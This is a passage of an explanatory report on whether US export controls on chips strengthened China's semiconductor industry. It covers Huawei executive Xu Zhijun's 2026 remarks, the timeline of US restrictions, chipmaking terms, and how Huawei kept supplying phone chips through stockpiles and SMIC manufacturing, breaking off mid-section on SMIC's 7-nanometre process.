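# Huawei's thanks to the United States: did sanctions strengthen China's chip industry?

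## What Xu Zhijun said, and the chip terms needed to follow it

Huawei is a Chinese technology company based in Shenzhen that makes telecoms network equipment and smartphones and designs many of its own chips. The United States has restricted what Huawei can buy since 2019, and since 2022 it has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole. In late May 2026 Xu Zhijun, a senior Huawei executive who goes by Eric Xu in English, thanked the US for the pressure. Xu argued that China would not have developed the chip technology Huawei had just announced without being forced to, and that the country's chip supply chain had now truly begun to grow.

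The Biden administration argued that export controls would slow China's technological development and keep the US ahead in fields like AI, as Lim (2025) recounts in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*. If Xu is right, the controls have at least partly had the opposite effect. Some Americans agree. Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chip maker Nvidia, has argued that cutting Chinese firms off from American hardware would only push them to build competing products.

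### The statement and where it comes from

Xu was answering a question about how Huawei came up with LogicFolding, its method of designing one circuit across two or more stacked layers of silicon. He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, had presented the method at a chip conference on Monday 25 May. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips* gives Xu's reply in English, taken from the website Huawei Central. Xu said that Huawei "wouldn't have done something like this" if the US had not "forced" China, "our companies" and the industry as a whole into it. He then thanked the US "for enabling our country's semiconductor industry chain to truly grow", and added that the momentum was now very good and that everyone recognised and supported the effort.

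TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government* gives a second translation, from a Chinese original on Weixin (known abroad as WeChat). It differs from the Tom's Hardware version in only two small ways. It has "our company" instead of "our companies" (Chinese nouns usually carry no plural, so the original may allow either), and Xu says Huawei "wouldn't have been able to do" this instead of "wouldn't have done".

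The difference matters because "wouldn't have done" is a claim about motive, which is much easier to defend than a claim about ability. Huawei could perhaps have built such a thing earlier, but it had no reason to while foreign suppliers were taking its orders. "Wouldn't have been able to" implies that the pressure itself created the skill, but a ban on buying something does not teach anyone how to make it.

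Xu's thanks can be dated to within a few days, but it is less clear which outlet printed them first. CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, reported on two interviews with Xu published on Sunday 31 May, one each by the Chinese chip trade outlets Jiwei and SemiInsights. Huawei confirmed to CGTN that both were genuine. But CGTN's report does not include the thanks, and neither Tom's Hardware nor TechRadar names the Chinese outlet that first printed them. *Huawei Chairman Thanks US Sanctions, Claims 1.4nm Equivalent by 2031*, from the aggregator gentic news, credits only Huawei Central and a social media account. Xu probably made the remark in the same round of interviews, in the week after He's presentation, but Huawei confirmed only the two interviews CGTN asked about, which may not include it.

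Some outlets also got Xu's job wrong. *Huawei CEO thanks US for sanctions* (Hüseynzadə, 2026), for example, calls him the chief executive. Xu is a deputy chairman and the current rotating chairman, a post that a few senior executives hold in turn. The chief executive is Ren Zhengfei, who founded the company.

Most headlines left out a concession that Xu made along with the thanks. According to TechRadar, Xu was not elated about Huawei's chip work because the company is still some years behind. An anonymous blog post, *How Huawei Transformed US Pressures into a Semiconductor Growth Engine* (2026), says that when asked about being satisfied, Xu replied that competitors had done the same thing a decade ago. The post gives no source and calls the interview an "interrogation", so it is weak evidence for the exact figure. Fortune (2026) put the gap at about five years between what the Taiwanese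 manufacturer TSMC can produce and what Huawei can produce with its Chinese manufacturing partner, SMIC.

Within days, on 4 June, China's Ministry of Commerce spokesperson He Yongqian said the same restrictions had "severely harmed the legitimate rights and interests of Chinese companies", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). Her statement and Xu's can both be true, because when Huawei loses a foreign supplier, Huawei is worse off but the Chinese supplier that gets the order instead is better off. The speakers also had different aims. The ministry was asking Washington to lift the restrictions, while Xu was promoting a design method. In the Jiwei interview, as CGTN reported it, Xu urged other chipmakers to adopt Huawei's approach because it would let them make competitive chips more cheaply on older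 manufacturing technology.

### What Huawei's leaders said before and after

Huawei at first presented the US sanctions as damage it could survive, and nobody was yet claiming that they had helped the company. In May 2019, the US put Huawei on its Entity List (foreign organisations to which suppliers may not sell controlled goods without a licence). Ren gave a series of interviews days later, and in TechCentral's *Huawei founder defiant in face of existential threat* (2019) he conceded that the curbs would reduce Huawei's two-year lead over Ericsson and Nokia, its rivals in network equipment. Huawei published that month's transcripts in *采访实录* (2019). Near the front is a picture of a Second World War Il-2 aircraft, full of bullet holes and still flying home, with a motto that roughly means nobody gets a thick skin without scars.

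Five years later Ren, Huawei's founder, was still cautious. In October 2024 he would not say that the company's survival was assured, even though it had returned to the premium smartphone market in August 2023 and taken in almost $100 billion in sales that year, Fortune (2024) reported.

In June 2025 Ren gave an interview to *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, which ran it on the front page. Ren said Huawei's individual chips were still a generation behind the US, a line Tom's Hardware used for its headline, *'Our single chips still lag behind the US by a generation'*. Ren also said that the US was exaggerating Huawei's achievements and that the company was "not that great", but thought Chinese firms could keep up by combining several weaker chips. Ren had an obvious reason to be modest that week. As Lim noted, American and Chinese officials were in London for trade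 talks that might cover export controls, and a company that looks less threatening is less likely to be targeted. Another theme of the interview seems at odds with the later thanks. The heading in the translation by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, is about how a country makes more progress when it is more open.

Xu is not alone in China in arguing that the pressure helped. Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecoms industry association, told China Daily that earlier restrictions had "ironically catalyzed China's progress in chips". Xu had made part of the argument in September 2025 at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference. *Huawei Connect 2025*, a note by the market research firm Forrester, summarises Xu as telling the audience that export controls had forced Huawei to build a domestic supply chain or risk obsolescence. In May 2026, Xu repeated this point, thanked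 the United States, and claimed that industry across China had benefited.

After May the tone became bolder. In August 2026 Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist warned that Western chip companies, including Nvidia, were nearing physical limits they could not get past, according to *Western chip giants could hit their limits* (Zhang, 2026). In September Huawei released a summary of a talk that Guo Ping, the chairman of its supervisory board, gave to new graduates. Guo said Huawei's goal in computing is to become Nvidia. Zhou (2026) translated the main points in *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia*.

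Then Ren joined in. On 26 November 2026 *The New York Times* published an interview that it had conducted in October at the Shenzhen headquarters, where executives call one gilded hallway the Trump Corridor. "Pass on our thanks to him," Ren said of the US president, whose first administration began the campaign against Huawei. Stan (2026), in *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump*, adds that Ren described Huawei as having become "a company of our own country" after the crackdown, and expected China to overtake the US in chips eventually. The interview appeared two days after a federal jury in New York convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets and of bank fraud linked to Iran. (Huawei said the verdicts had no legal or factual merit.)

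These statements come almost entirely from Huawei, which has customers, officials and its own staff to reassure, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They show how the company's account of the restrictions changed over seven years, from something to survive to something to be thankful for. The admissions are more useful, since an executive has less to gain from saying that the company's chips are a generation old.

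### How companies make a chip

Testing Xu's claim takes some vocabulary, because "the chip industry" covers several different businesses and the restrictions have hit them unequally.

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries many transistors, which are electronic switches. Xinmin Evening News (2026), in an explainer prompted by Huawei's announcement, compares the chip to a microscopic city with transistors for buildings and electrons for residents. The main chip in a modern smartphone has more than 15 billion transistors, each smaller than a virus, and the largest chips in AI data centres have hundreds of billions. These figures come from the US Semiconductor Industry Association's annual report, which the Chinese research institute CCID translated as *2025 年美国半导体产业现状* (2025). For decades engineers improved chips mainly by shrinking the transistors so that more of them fitted. Moore's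 law is the observation that the number on a chip doubles about every two years.

Few companies do the whole job. The credit analysts Wang and Zhang (2024), in *优秀芯片企业的信用特征与优势*, sorted 23 large chip companies by what they do:

| Type of company | What it does | Number among the 23 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer without factories ("fabless") | Designs chips and pays others to make them | 6 | Nvidia, Qualcomm |
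| Foundry | Makes chips that others have designed | 3 | TSMC, Samsung |
| Integrated manufacturer | Designs and makes its own | 13 | Intel, Micron, SK Hynix |
| Packaging and testing firm | Encloses and connects finished chips | 1 | Amkor |

Their count leaves out three groups that all the others depend on: chip-design software companies, manufacturing-machine makers, and chemical suppliers.

Huawei began as a chip designer, and its HiSilicon unit sent designs to foundries abroad to be made. The two product lines that matter most here are Kirin, for smartphones, and Ascend, for AI. Huawei depended on foundries accepting its orders, so restrictions on manufacturing could hurt it even though its engineers were as capable as before.

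A foundry starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon, and builds circuits on it layer by layer. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern of light onto the film, and then etch or add material according to the pattern. Printing the pattern is called lithography, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, so they print much finer lines. The Dutch company ASML makes the EUV machines, and China has been unable to import them since 2019, as The Standard's *Huawei bets on speed over shrinking transistors to sidestep US chip sanctions* explains.

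A foundry with only DUV machines can still make fairly advanced chips. It splits one fine layer into several coarser patterns and prints them one after another, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the one before, so costs go up and more chips come out faulty. The share of chips that work is called the yield. Yield is behind much of the disagreement about China's progress, because a foundry can show that the method is possible by making a few working chips, but it has to make millions at a decent yield to have a business.

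Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and is named with a number of nanometres, such as 7 or 3. A smaller number means more densely packed transistors, but it no longer corresponds to the length of anything on the chip. Fortune reported that Huawei would start making "1.4-nanometer chips" by 2031, which, taken literally, suggests that Huawei expects to match the most advanced foundries at their own process. CGTN described the target more accurately as the equivalent of 1.4-nanometre-class density, which Huawei hopes to reach with its new design method while still using older manufacturing technology.

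An AI chip's processor needs enormous amounts of data, and it sits idle when memory cannot supply that data fast enough. Manufacturers therefore put high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. HBM is a stack of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. Making it takes different skills from making processors, and different companies are good at it.

The last stage is packaging, in which a manufacturer connects the finished pieces of silicon to one another and to the rest of the device. Packaging has become more important because it can combine several chips into something that works like one bigger chip, which is what Ren was counting on in June 2025. It does not improve the transistors, though, so two chips from an older process may match the speed of one from a newer process, but they will usually need more silicon and electricity to do it.

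### Two questions inside one claim

Xu's statement combines two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether Chinese companies now make more of the chips, machines and materials that China uses. The second is whether those companies are more capable than they would have been without the US restrictions.

The answers could differ. Suppose Huawei used to order a phone chip from TSMC and now orders a slower one from SMIC. Chinese production has gone up by one chip, but Huawei's phone is worse. Whether China ends up more capable depends on what SMIC learns from the order, how fast, and what it would have learned anyway with foreign machines and other customers.

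An article in Tom's Hardware illustrates the split without mentioning it. It says the restrictions sent revenue to Chinese chip designers, who could then spend more on research, but it estimates that the restrictions also delayed Chinese AI development by a few years. Someone who cares mostly about where the factories are will call that a success for China, but someone who cares about who has the best AI systems this year may not.

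We can count whether China makes more at home, although the figures are patchy. To judge whether sanctions made its chip industry more capable, we have to compare it with a counterfactual, a history without sanctions, which nobody can observe directly. Xu's evidence is better for some parts of that comparison than for others. As a rotating chairman of Huawei, he is well placed to know whether its engineers would have bothered with LogicFolding while TSMC was still taking their orders, and the answer "no" is quite believable. But Huawei could still be worse off, because with access to the best foundry in the world it would have had little need for the workaround and might well be selling better chips without it. Xu also speaks for the country's whole supply chain, which includes hundreds of companies whose plans, budgets and alternatives Huawei can see only from outside.

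## What the US restrictions block, and when each was imposed

The measures Xu thanked the United States for were imposed over seven years and disrupt chipmaking at different points. Some stopped suppliers from selling to Huawei. Others kept Nvidia's best AI chips out of China. That hurt the Chinese companies that wanted to buy them but did little harm to Huawei, which sells a rival product.

Nearly all of these measures are export controls, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces. An export control usually requires the seller to apply for a licence, and seldom bans a sale outright. The bureau announces in advance how it will judge applications. It almost always refuses them under a "presumption of denial", but may approve or refuse them under "case-by-case review". Washington can therefore loosen a control considerably without repealing it, by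 switching from the first policy to the second.

| Date | Measure | What it cut off |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Entity List | American parts and software for Huawei |
| Mid-2019 | Lapse of a Dutch export licence | EUV machines for all of China |
| May and August 2020 | Wider foreign direct product rule | Foreign foundries, then other firms' chips, for Huawei |
| October 2022 and October 2023 | Controls on China as a whole | Advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools |
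| December 2024 | Memory controls | HBM |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, eased that August | A weaker AI chip designed for China |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 | Nothing new (a relaxation) |
| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries | AI chips bought through offices abroad |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Large-scale rental of AI chips abroad |

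### Parts and software: the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) listed Huawei and 68 affiliates in 26 countries and territories, including its chip design unit, HiSilicon. From 16 May 2019, suppliers needed a licence to send these companies anything under US export jurisdiction, with a presumption of denial. The bureau included the affiliates because it expected Huawei to use them to get round the rule. It added 46 more affiliates in August 2019 and another 38 in August 2020.

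Huawei lost Google's apps on its new phones and support from the American companies whose software most chip designers use. It could still buy many other products, however. In 2019, US jurisdiction covered American products, but it covered most foreign products only if controlled American content made up more than a quarter of their value. TSMC's chips fell below that threshold, so the Taiwanese foundry kept making Huawei's processors. Even Micron, an American memory maker, restarted some shipments within weeks after deciding that the rule did not cover them.

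The US also made deliberate exceptions. Within days the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) issued a temporary general licence, which let suppliers keep existing Huawei phones and networks running, including the networks of some rural American phone companies. It was meant to last 90 days, but the bureau kept extending it until August 2020. Individual licences mattered more in the long run. According to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in 2021, Huawei's suppliers received 113 licences, worth about $61 billion, in under six months from November 2020. Actual shipments were probably smaller, since a licence only permits a sale, but Huawei was not completely cut off in those years. For instance, Qualcomm could sell it 4G phone chips until the US revoked that licence in 2024.

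The bureau officially based the listing on a 13-count federal indictment in New York, which accused Huawei of supplying American goods and financial services to Iran without permission and of conspiring to obstruct the officials who enforce sanctions. The bureau needed only "reasonable cause to believe" that Huawei had acted against US security or foreign policy interests, so it did not have to prove the charges.

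Prosecutors had to meet a much higher standard, and they did not win a conviction until November 2026. In February 2020 they widened the case to 16 counts, adding racketeering and a conspiracy to steal trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Subsidiaries Charged in Racketeering Conspiracy*. Huawei faced 12 counts at trial. *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the jury heard more than 60 prosecution witnesses over two months and found Huawei guilty on 10 counts, including bank fraud, wire fraud, sanctions violations and the trade secrets charge. The jury acquitted it of the other two, racketeering and conspiring to obstruct justice. Three subsidiaries were also found guilty, according to *Federal jury convicts Huawei of stealing US trade secrets, violating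 Iran sanctions* (Betz, 2026). Huawei denies wrongdoing on the counts it lost, and the Chinese government says it opposes US suppression of Chinese companies, according to The Dispute Index's *Huawei's US conviction* (2026).

The verdict supports the reason the US gave in 2019, but it has little bearing on Xu's claim. If the aim was to punish Huawei for its dealings with Iran, the measure of success is how much the listing hurt Huawei, and a stronger Chinese supply chain seven years later is an unwelcome side effect. That side effect is a failure of the policy only if the US was trying to hold back China's chip industry, an aim it adopted later.

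### Foundry orders: the foreign direct product rule

In May 2020 the US restricted TSMC's production of chips for Huawei. It used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, however little American content they contain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) applied a new version of the rule to Huawei and its listed affiliates. A foundry anywhere now needed a licence to make a chip to Huawei's design on American equipment if it knew the chip was going to Huawei. This covered TSMC, which makes chips in Taiwan but, like every advanced foundry, uses American machines and software.

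Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, such as the phone processors that Taiwan's MediaTek sells to many brands. In August the bureau removed the condition about design, so the rule covered almost any chip made with American technology if Huawei was a party to the deal. The US said both changes were meant to stop Huawei from getting around the Entity List.

TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May 2020. The bureau let foundries finish chips already in production, and deliveries ended in mid-September. Huawei had accounted for about a seventh of TSMC's revenue the year before.

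The 2020 rule fits Xu's word "forced" best. The 2019 listing made Huawei replace parts and software, often with foreign substitutes. The 2020 rule covered most of those substitutes too, which left Huawei with either manufacturing in China or foreign suppliers that had a US licence.

In May 2025 the bureau applied the same legal reasoning to Huawei's customers. It warned companies around the world that using Ascend chips risked breaking US export law, because Huawei had probably needed American technology to produce them and had no licence for it.

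### Chipmaking machines

A Chinese foundry that takes over TSMC's work needs machines, and the most important refusal to supply them formally came from the Netherlands. ASML needs a Dutch licence to export EUV machines. The Dutch government had granted one for China but let it lapse in mid-2019 after lobbying by US officials. Chinese foundries therefore rely on DUV and multipatterning for their finest layers.

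In December 2020, the US put SMIC, China's leading foundry, on the Entity List over alleged links to the Chinese military. It applied a presumption of denial only to export licence applications for equipment needed exclusively for processes of 10 nanometres and below. It considered other applications case by case and approved most of them.

The October 2022 controls applied to all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised them a year later, describes the original rules as covering advanced chips, supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing. Chinese factories making processors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, or memory beyond set limits, could no longer get American tools without a licence. Americans also needed permission to work on such production in China. This hurt Chinese plants quickly, because toolmakers'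 engineers install and maintain the machines, and several companies withdrew their staff.

Factories using older processes could still buy equipment. Many machines can serve both older and newer processes, so the restrictions depended heavily on buyers being honest about their plans. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers were also outside much of the US rule until their own governments imposed controls. Japan's took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch controls on the better DUV machines followed that September, which gave Chinese foundries most of a year to stock up. The foundries also kept the machines they had already installed.

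### High-bandwidth memory

By 2024 a Chinese AI chip designer might be able to get processors from SMIC, but it still needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US made nearly all the world's supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), published that December, placed HBM under export controls, and the foreign direct product rule extended them to the Korean factories. The bureau based the limit on the memory's bandwidth per unit area and set it low enough to cover every type of HBM then in production.

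The control covered HBM sold separately. HBM packaged inside a finished AI chip counted as part of that chip, so Nvidia could still ship large amounts of it to China in chips weak enough to be sold there. But those chips were no use to Huawei in making its own. Huawei lost its normal supply of new foreign HBM, though it had stockpiled some beforehand.

The stated aims had also grown. When it announced the December 2024 package, the bureau said it wanted to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair the growth of a Chinese semiconductor industry independent of foreign suppliers. Xu's thanks most directly contradict the second aim.

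### Finished AI chips

The US has changed its rules on finished AI chips most often. The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits, so Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had much the same processing power but exchanged data more slowly.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test and relied mainly on "total processing performance". This is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The main limit was 4,800, and an H100 scores almost 16,000. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has very fast memory. That makes it weak for training AI models but quite good for running them.

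Officials gave two kinds of reason for these controls. In 2022 the bureau formally justified them by citing military computing, including weapons design, and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had gone further, saying in a speech on technology that the US should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain fields, including advanced chips. Outsiders can hardly check the effect on military computing, since China does not publish what its military computers run on. The US lead is easier to measure, and most of the public argument about whether the controls worked is about that.

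The Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and then reversed itself. Reports give different dates because each step came in stages, which Nvidia described in its filings to the US securities regulator. The government told Nvidia on 9 April that the H20 needed a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia told investors the next day. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences, and this is often given as the end of the ban. But the first licences came only in August, so the H20 was blocked for about four months. The administration also wanted 15% of the H20 revenue.

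ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces a later, bigger relaxation to Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, in October 2025. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, if the US received 25%. The US collects this money through a tariff, as the law firm Covington explains in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, the rules require testing in an American laboratory, and the US charges the 25% tariff when the chips arrive for the test. The US probably routes the chips this way because its Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

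On 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 to case-by-case review, provided that their memory was also below a set speed. The performance threshold is more than four times the 2023 limit. The seller has to show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The rule does not let Huawei buy an H200, because Huawei is still on the Entity List.

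The reasoning behind the controls had changed, although lawyers could read the new conditions as the old policy with exceptions. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement (2026) that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This was in keeping with the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) recounts that the plan called for exporting American AI technology to allied countries. China is not one of those allies, but the H200 policy applied some of the same logic to it. In 2022 the US treated a Chinese company that bought Nvidia chips as a security problem, but by 2026 it could also see that company as a customer it didn't want to lose to Huawei.

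Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. By then, the obstacle was largely Beijing's own limits on imports. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the internet company Tencent received their first deliveries in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

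Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November it said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to import them.

### Subsidiaries and rented computers

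A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can try to use it abroad, most simply by buying it through a subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. The US began requiring licences for such sales in November 2023. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved that requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a much larger scheme that would have sorted every country into tiers for chip exports (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and some sellers apparently concluded that the older requirement no longer applied either.

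The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirms that sellers need a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. It allows data centres to keep running the chips they already have. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) reports an estimate that Chinese companies had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips through subsidiaries abroad. If that is even roughly right, the controls were much looser in practice than on paper, and China's AI companies needed Huawei's chips less than the rules alone would suggest.

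Transport Topics' *US Tightens Export Controls on Chinese Subsidiaries* reports that in September 2025 the bureau extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Before then, Huawei could in principle set up a new subsidiary and buy through it until the US noticed and listed it. The US suspended the rule six weeks later, during its trade truce with China. The suspension runs until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal.

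Renting chips was harder to stop, because export controls apply to goods that move. A Chinese developer could run its software from China on Nvidia chips in Singapore, without any chip crossing the border. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that the Singapore company Megaspeed is suspected of selling this kind of access. The January rule on H200s had dealt with remote users only as a condition of licences for China.

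The US closed much of the gap in November 2026. A seller now needs a licence for AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance of 12 million. That is roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster by the standards of the leading AI developers. Operators cannot get under the limit by dividing the work among linked sites.

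The same rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the Bureau of Industry and Security thinks chips are likely to leak from there to China. US-owned buyers are exempt. The rule also makes it harder for foundries to accept a chip designer's assurance that an advanced chip is not meant for AI, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim more narrowly, as stopping customers from using foreign data centres to get round the limits on shipping chips.

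### The position in December 2026

Huawei is still on the Entity List and still cannot order from TSMC. China cannot import EUV machines, and export controls still cover HBM and the better chipmaking tools. These restrictions have the most effect on what Huawei can manufacture. The relaxations of 2025 and 2026 left them in place and instead eased the sale of finished Nvidia chips to other Chinese companies. Chips above the H200's class still face a presumption of denial. The H200 can legally be sold with a licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it.

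Congress wants tighter rules. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia chips reaching China through smugglers and middlemen. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profit before national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days from that date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

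## How Huawei kept making chips after losing TSMC

TSMC delivered its last chips to Huawei in September 2020, and Huawei did not have another advanced phone chip of its own until August 2023. In between, it relied mostly on its existing stock. It then introduced phone processors that SMIC makes in China, and by 2025 it was also selling hundreds of thousands of AI chips a year. Xu's account, in which pressure forced a Chinese industry to grow, fits the phone chips fairly well but the AI chips much less well, because until the end of 2025 many of the AI chips' most important parts came from Taiwan and South Korea.

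### Stockpiles

Huawei was stockpiling before the US put it on the Entity List. *Backfire*, a history of the export controls by ITIF, a Washington think tank that considers them a mistake, calculates that Huawei's stock of raw materials, which includes electronic components, grew by more than 86% from 2017 to 2018. On 17 May 2019, the day after the listing took effect, Huawei announced that it had enough vital chips to last at least a year. He Tingbo, then head of its chip unit, HiSilicon, told staff that the "Plan B" reserves were now part of "Plan A", according to Yicai Global.

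A year later the reserves were larger. CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020) cites a Nikkei report that Huawei had one and a half to two years' supply of Intel's server processors and Xilinx's programmable chips for base stations. Huawei also bought heavily from TSMC while it still could. In late 2019 TSMC began raising output of the Tiangang, the 7-nanometre chip at the centre of Huawei's 5G base stations, and shipped more than two million before the cut-off. TechCentral reported that the orders were so big that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand.

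This worked for network equipment. China's phone companies had built 690,000 5G base stations in about a year, so two million chips would supply many stations even if some needed several. Huawei told the carriers that it could keep supplying them through 2021 and beyond. But it was short of some lesser parts, and the Chinese substitutes could make a base station use more power. According to TechCentral's sources, Huawei promised to pay part of the carriers' extra electricity bills.

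Stockpiling chips worked badly for phones because Huawei needed tens of millions of processors a year, and buyers of expensive phones want a newer processor in each model. Barrett (2021), in *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off*, reports that the buying spree cut Huawei's cash flow by 61.5% in 2020, to $5.4 billion, and did little for phone sales. Sales also suffered because Huawei's phones had lost Google's apps. Shipments outside China fell 41% year on year in the last quarter of 2020. That winter, Huawei sold its budget brand, Honor, which could then buy foreign chips again.

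### From 16% of the market to zero

In the second quarter of 2020, HiSilicon was the world's third-largest supplier of smartphone processors, with 16% of the market, but by 2022 its share had fallen to zero, according to the market research firm Counterpoint. The firm said Huawei had used up its stock and could not get new chips from TSMC or Samsung. TechNode (2022) reports a zero share in the second quarter of 2022, while Yuan, also using Counterpoint data, gives 0.4% for that quarter and almost zero for the next. The difference is probably due to rounding. HiSilicon's revenue fell from $8.2 billion in 2020 to $1.5 billion in 2021, according to Gartner figures that Pan cites in *China’s semiconductor ambitions take a hit after Huawei’s HiSilicon drops out*.

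At this point the restrictions had done what their supporters hoped, and no Chinese foundry could replace TSMC. SMIC made one Huawei phone chip in 2020, the Kirin 710A, on a 14-nanometre process. Huawei's flagship chip that year, the Kirin 9000, was made by TSMC on a 5-nanometre process far beyond SMIC's ability. Huawei instead put Qualcomm processors in its better phones, which the US licence limited to 4G.

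Huawei was also replacing far simpler parts. In February 2023 Ren told a meeting of students and experts that over three years the company had replaced more than 13,000 components with Chinese ones and redesigned more than 4,000 circuit boards. Ma (2023), in *Huawei replaces 13,000 components in 3 years under US ban*, adds that some of the new parts were Huawei's own and that the boards had become stable only recently, once suitable domestic components were available. Ren also said of the moment of the cut-off, "My mind went blank" (Qu, *Huawei has replaced more than 13,000 parts, redesigned 4,000 circuit boards*).

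Huawei had to change the boards because a substitute part is rarely identical to the original. It may be a different size, need a different voltage or have its connections in other places, so engineers have to lay out the board again and test it. The work is slow, and Huawei would hardly have chosen to do it. The redesign is also probably the best example of Xu's point, since each replaced part meant a new order for Huawei or another Chinese company.

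The 13,000 figure deserves some caution because it comes from one speech, published by Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Every news report relies on that speech, including *Huawei has replaced thousands of U.S.-banned parts in its products, founder says* (Nellis and Hu, 2023). The figure also gives a connector worth a few cents the same weight as a processor worth a hundred dollars. HiSilicon's share of the phone-chip market was zero when Ren gave the figure, so Huawei could evidently replace 13,000 parts and still lack the one that mattered most to its phones.

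Huawei makes a similar claim about chips alone, saying it has mass-produced 381 of them in six years, which must mean 381 designs. The figure is evidence that HiSilicon's designers stayed busy and that Huawei found someone to make their chips. But it combines advanced processors with simpler chips that an older factory could make, so we can infer little from it about how good Chinese manufacturing has become.

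In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a new processor, the Kirin 9000s, which SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process called N+2. Two more Kirin chips followed on the same process, and HiSilicon's share of the phone-chip market recovered to 4% by early 2025, according to ITIF. SMIC made the Kirin 9030, used in the Mate 80 phones of late 2025, on its next process, N+3.

Huawei also had to design these chips without American software. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown of the Kirin 9030 for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) take the run of new Kirin chips as proof that Huawei had working Chinese design software by then. They don't think Chinese software can do everything the American software can.

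### How SMIC prints 7-nanometre chips

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its finest layers with DUV light and multipatterning. A single DUV exposure can print lines at a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) down to about 80 nanometres. The finest wires in the Kirin 9030 have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres.

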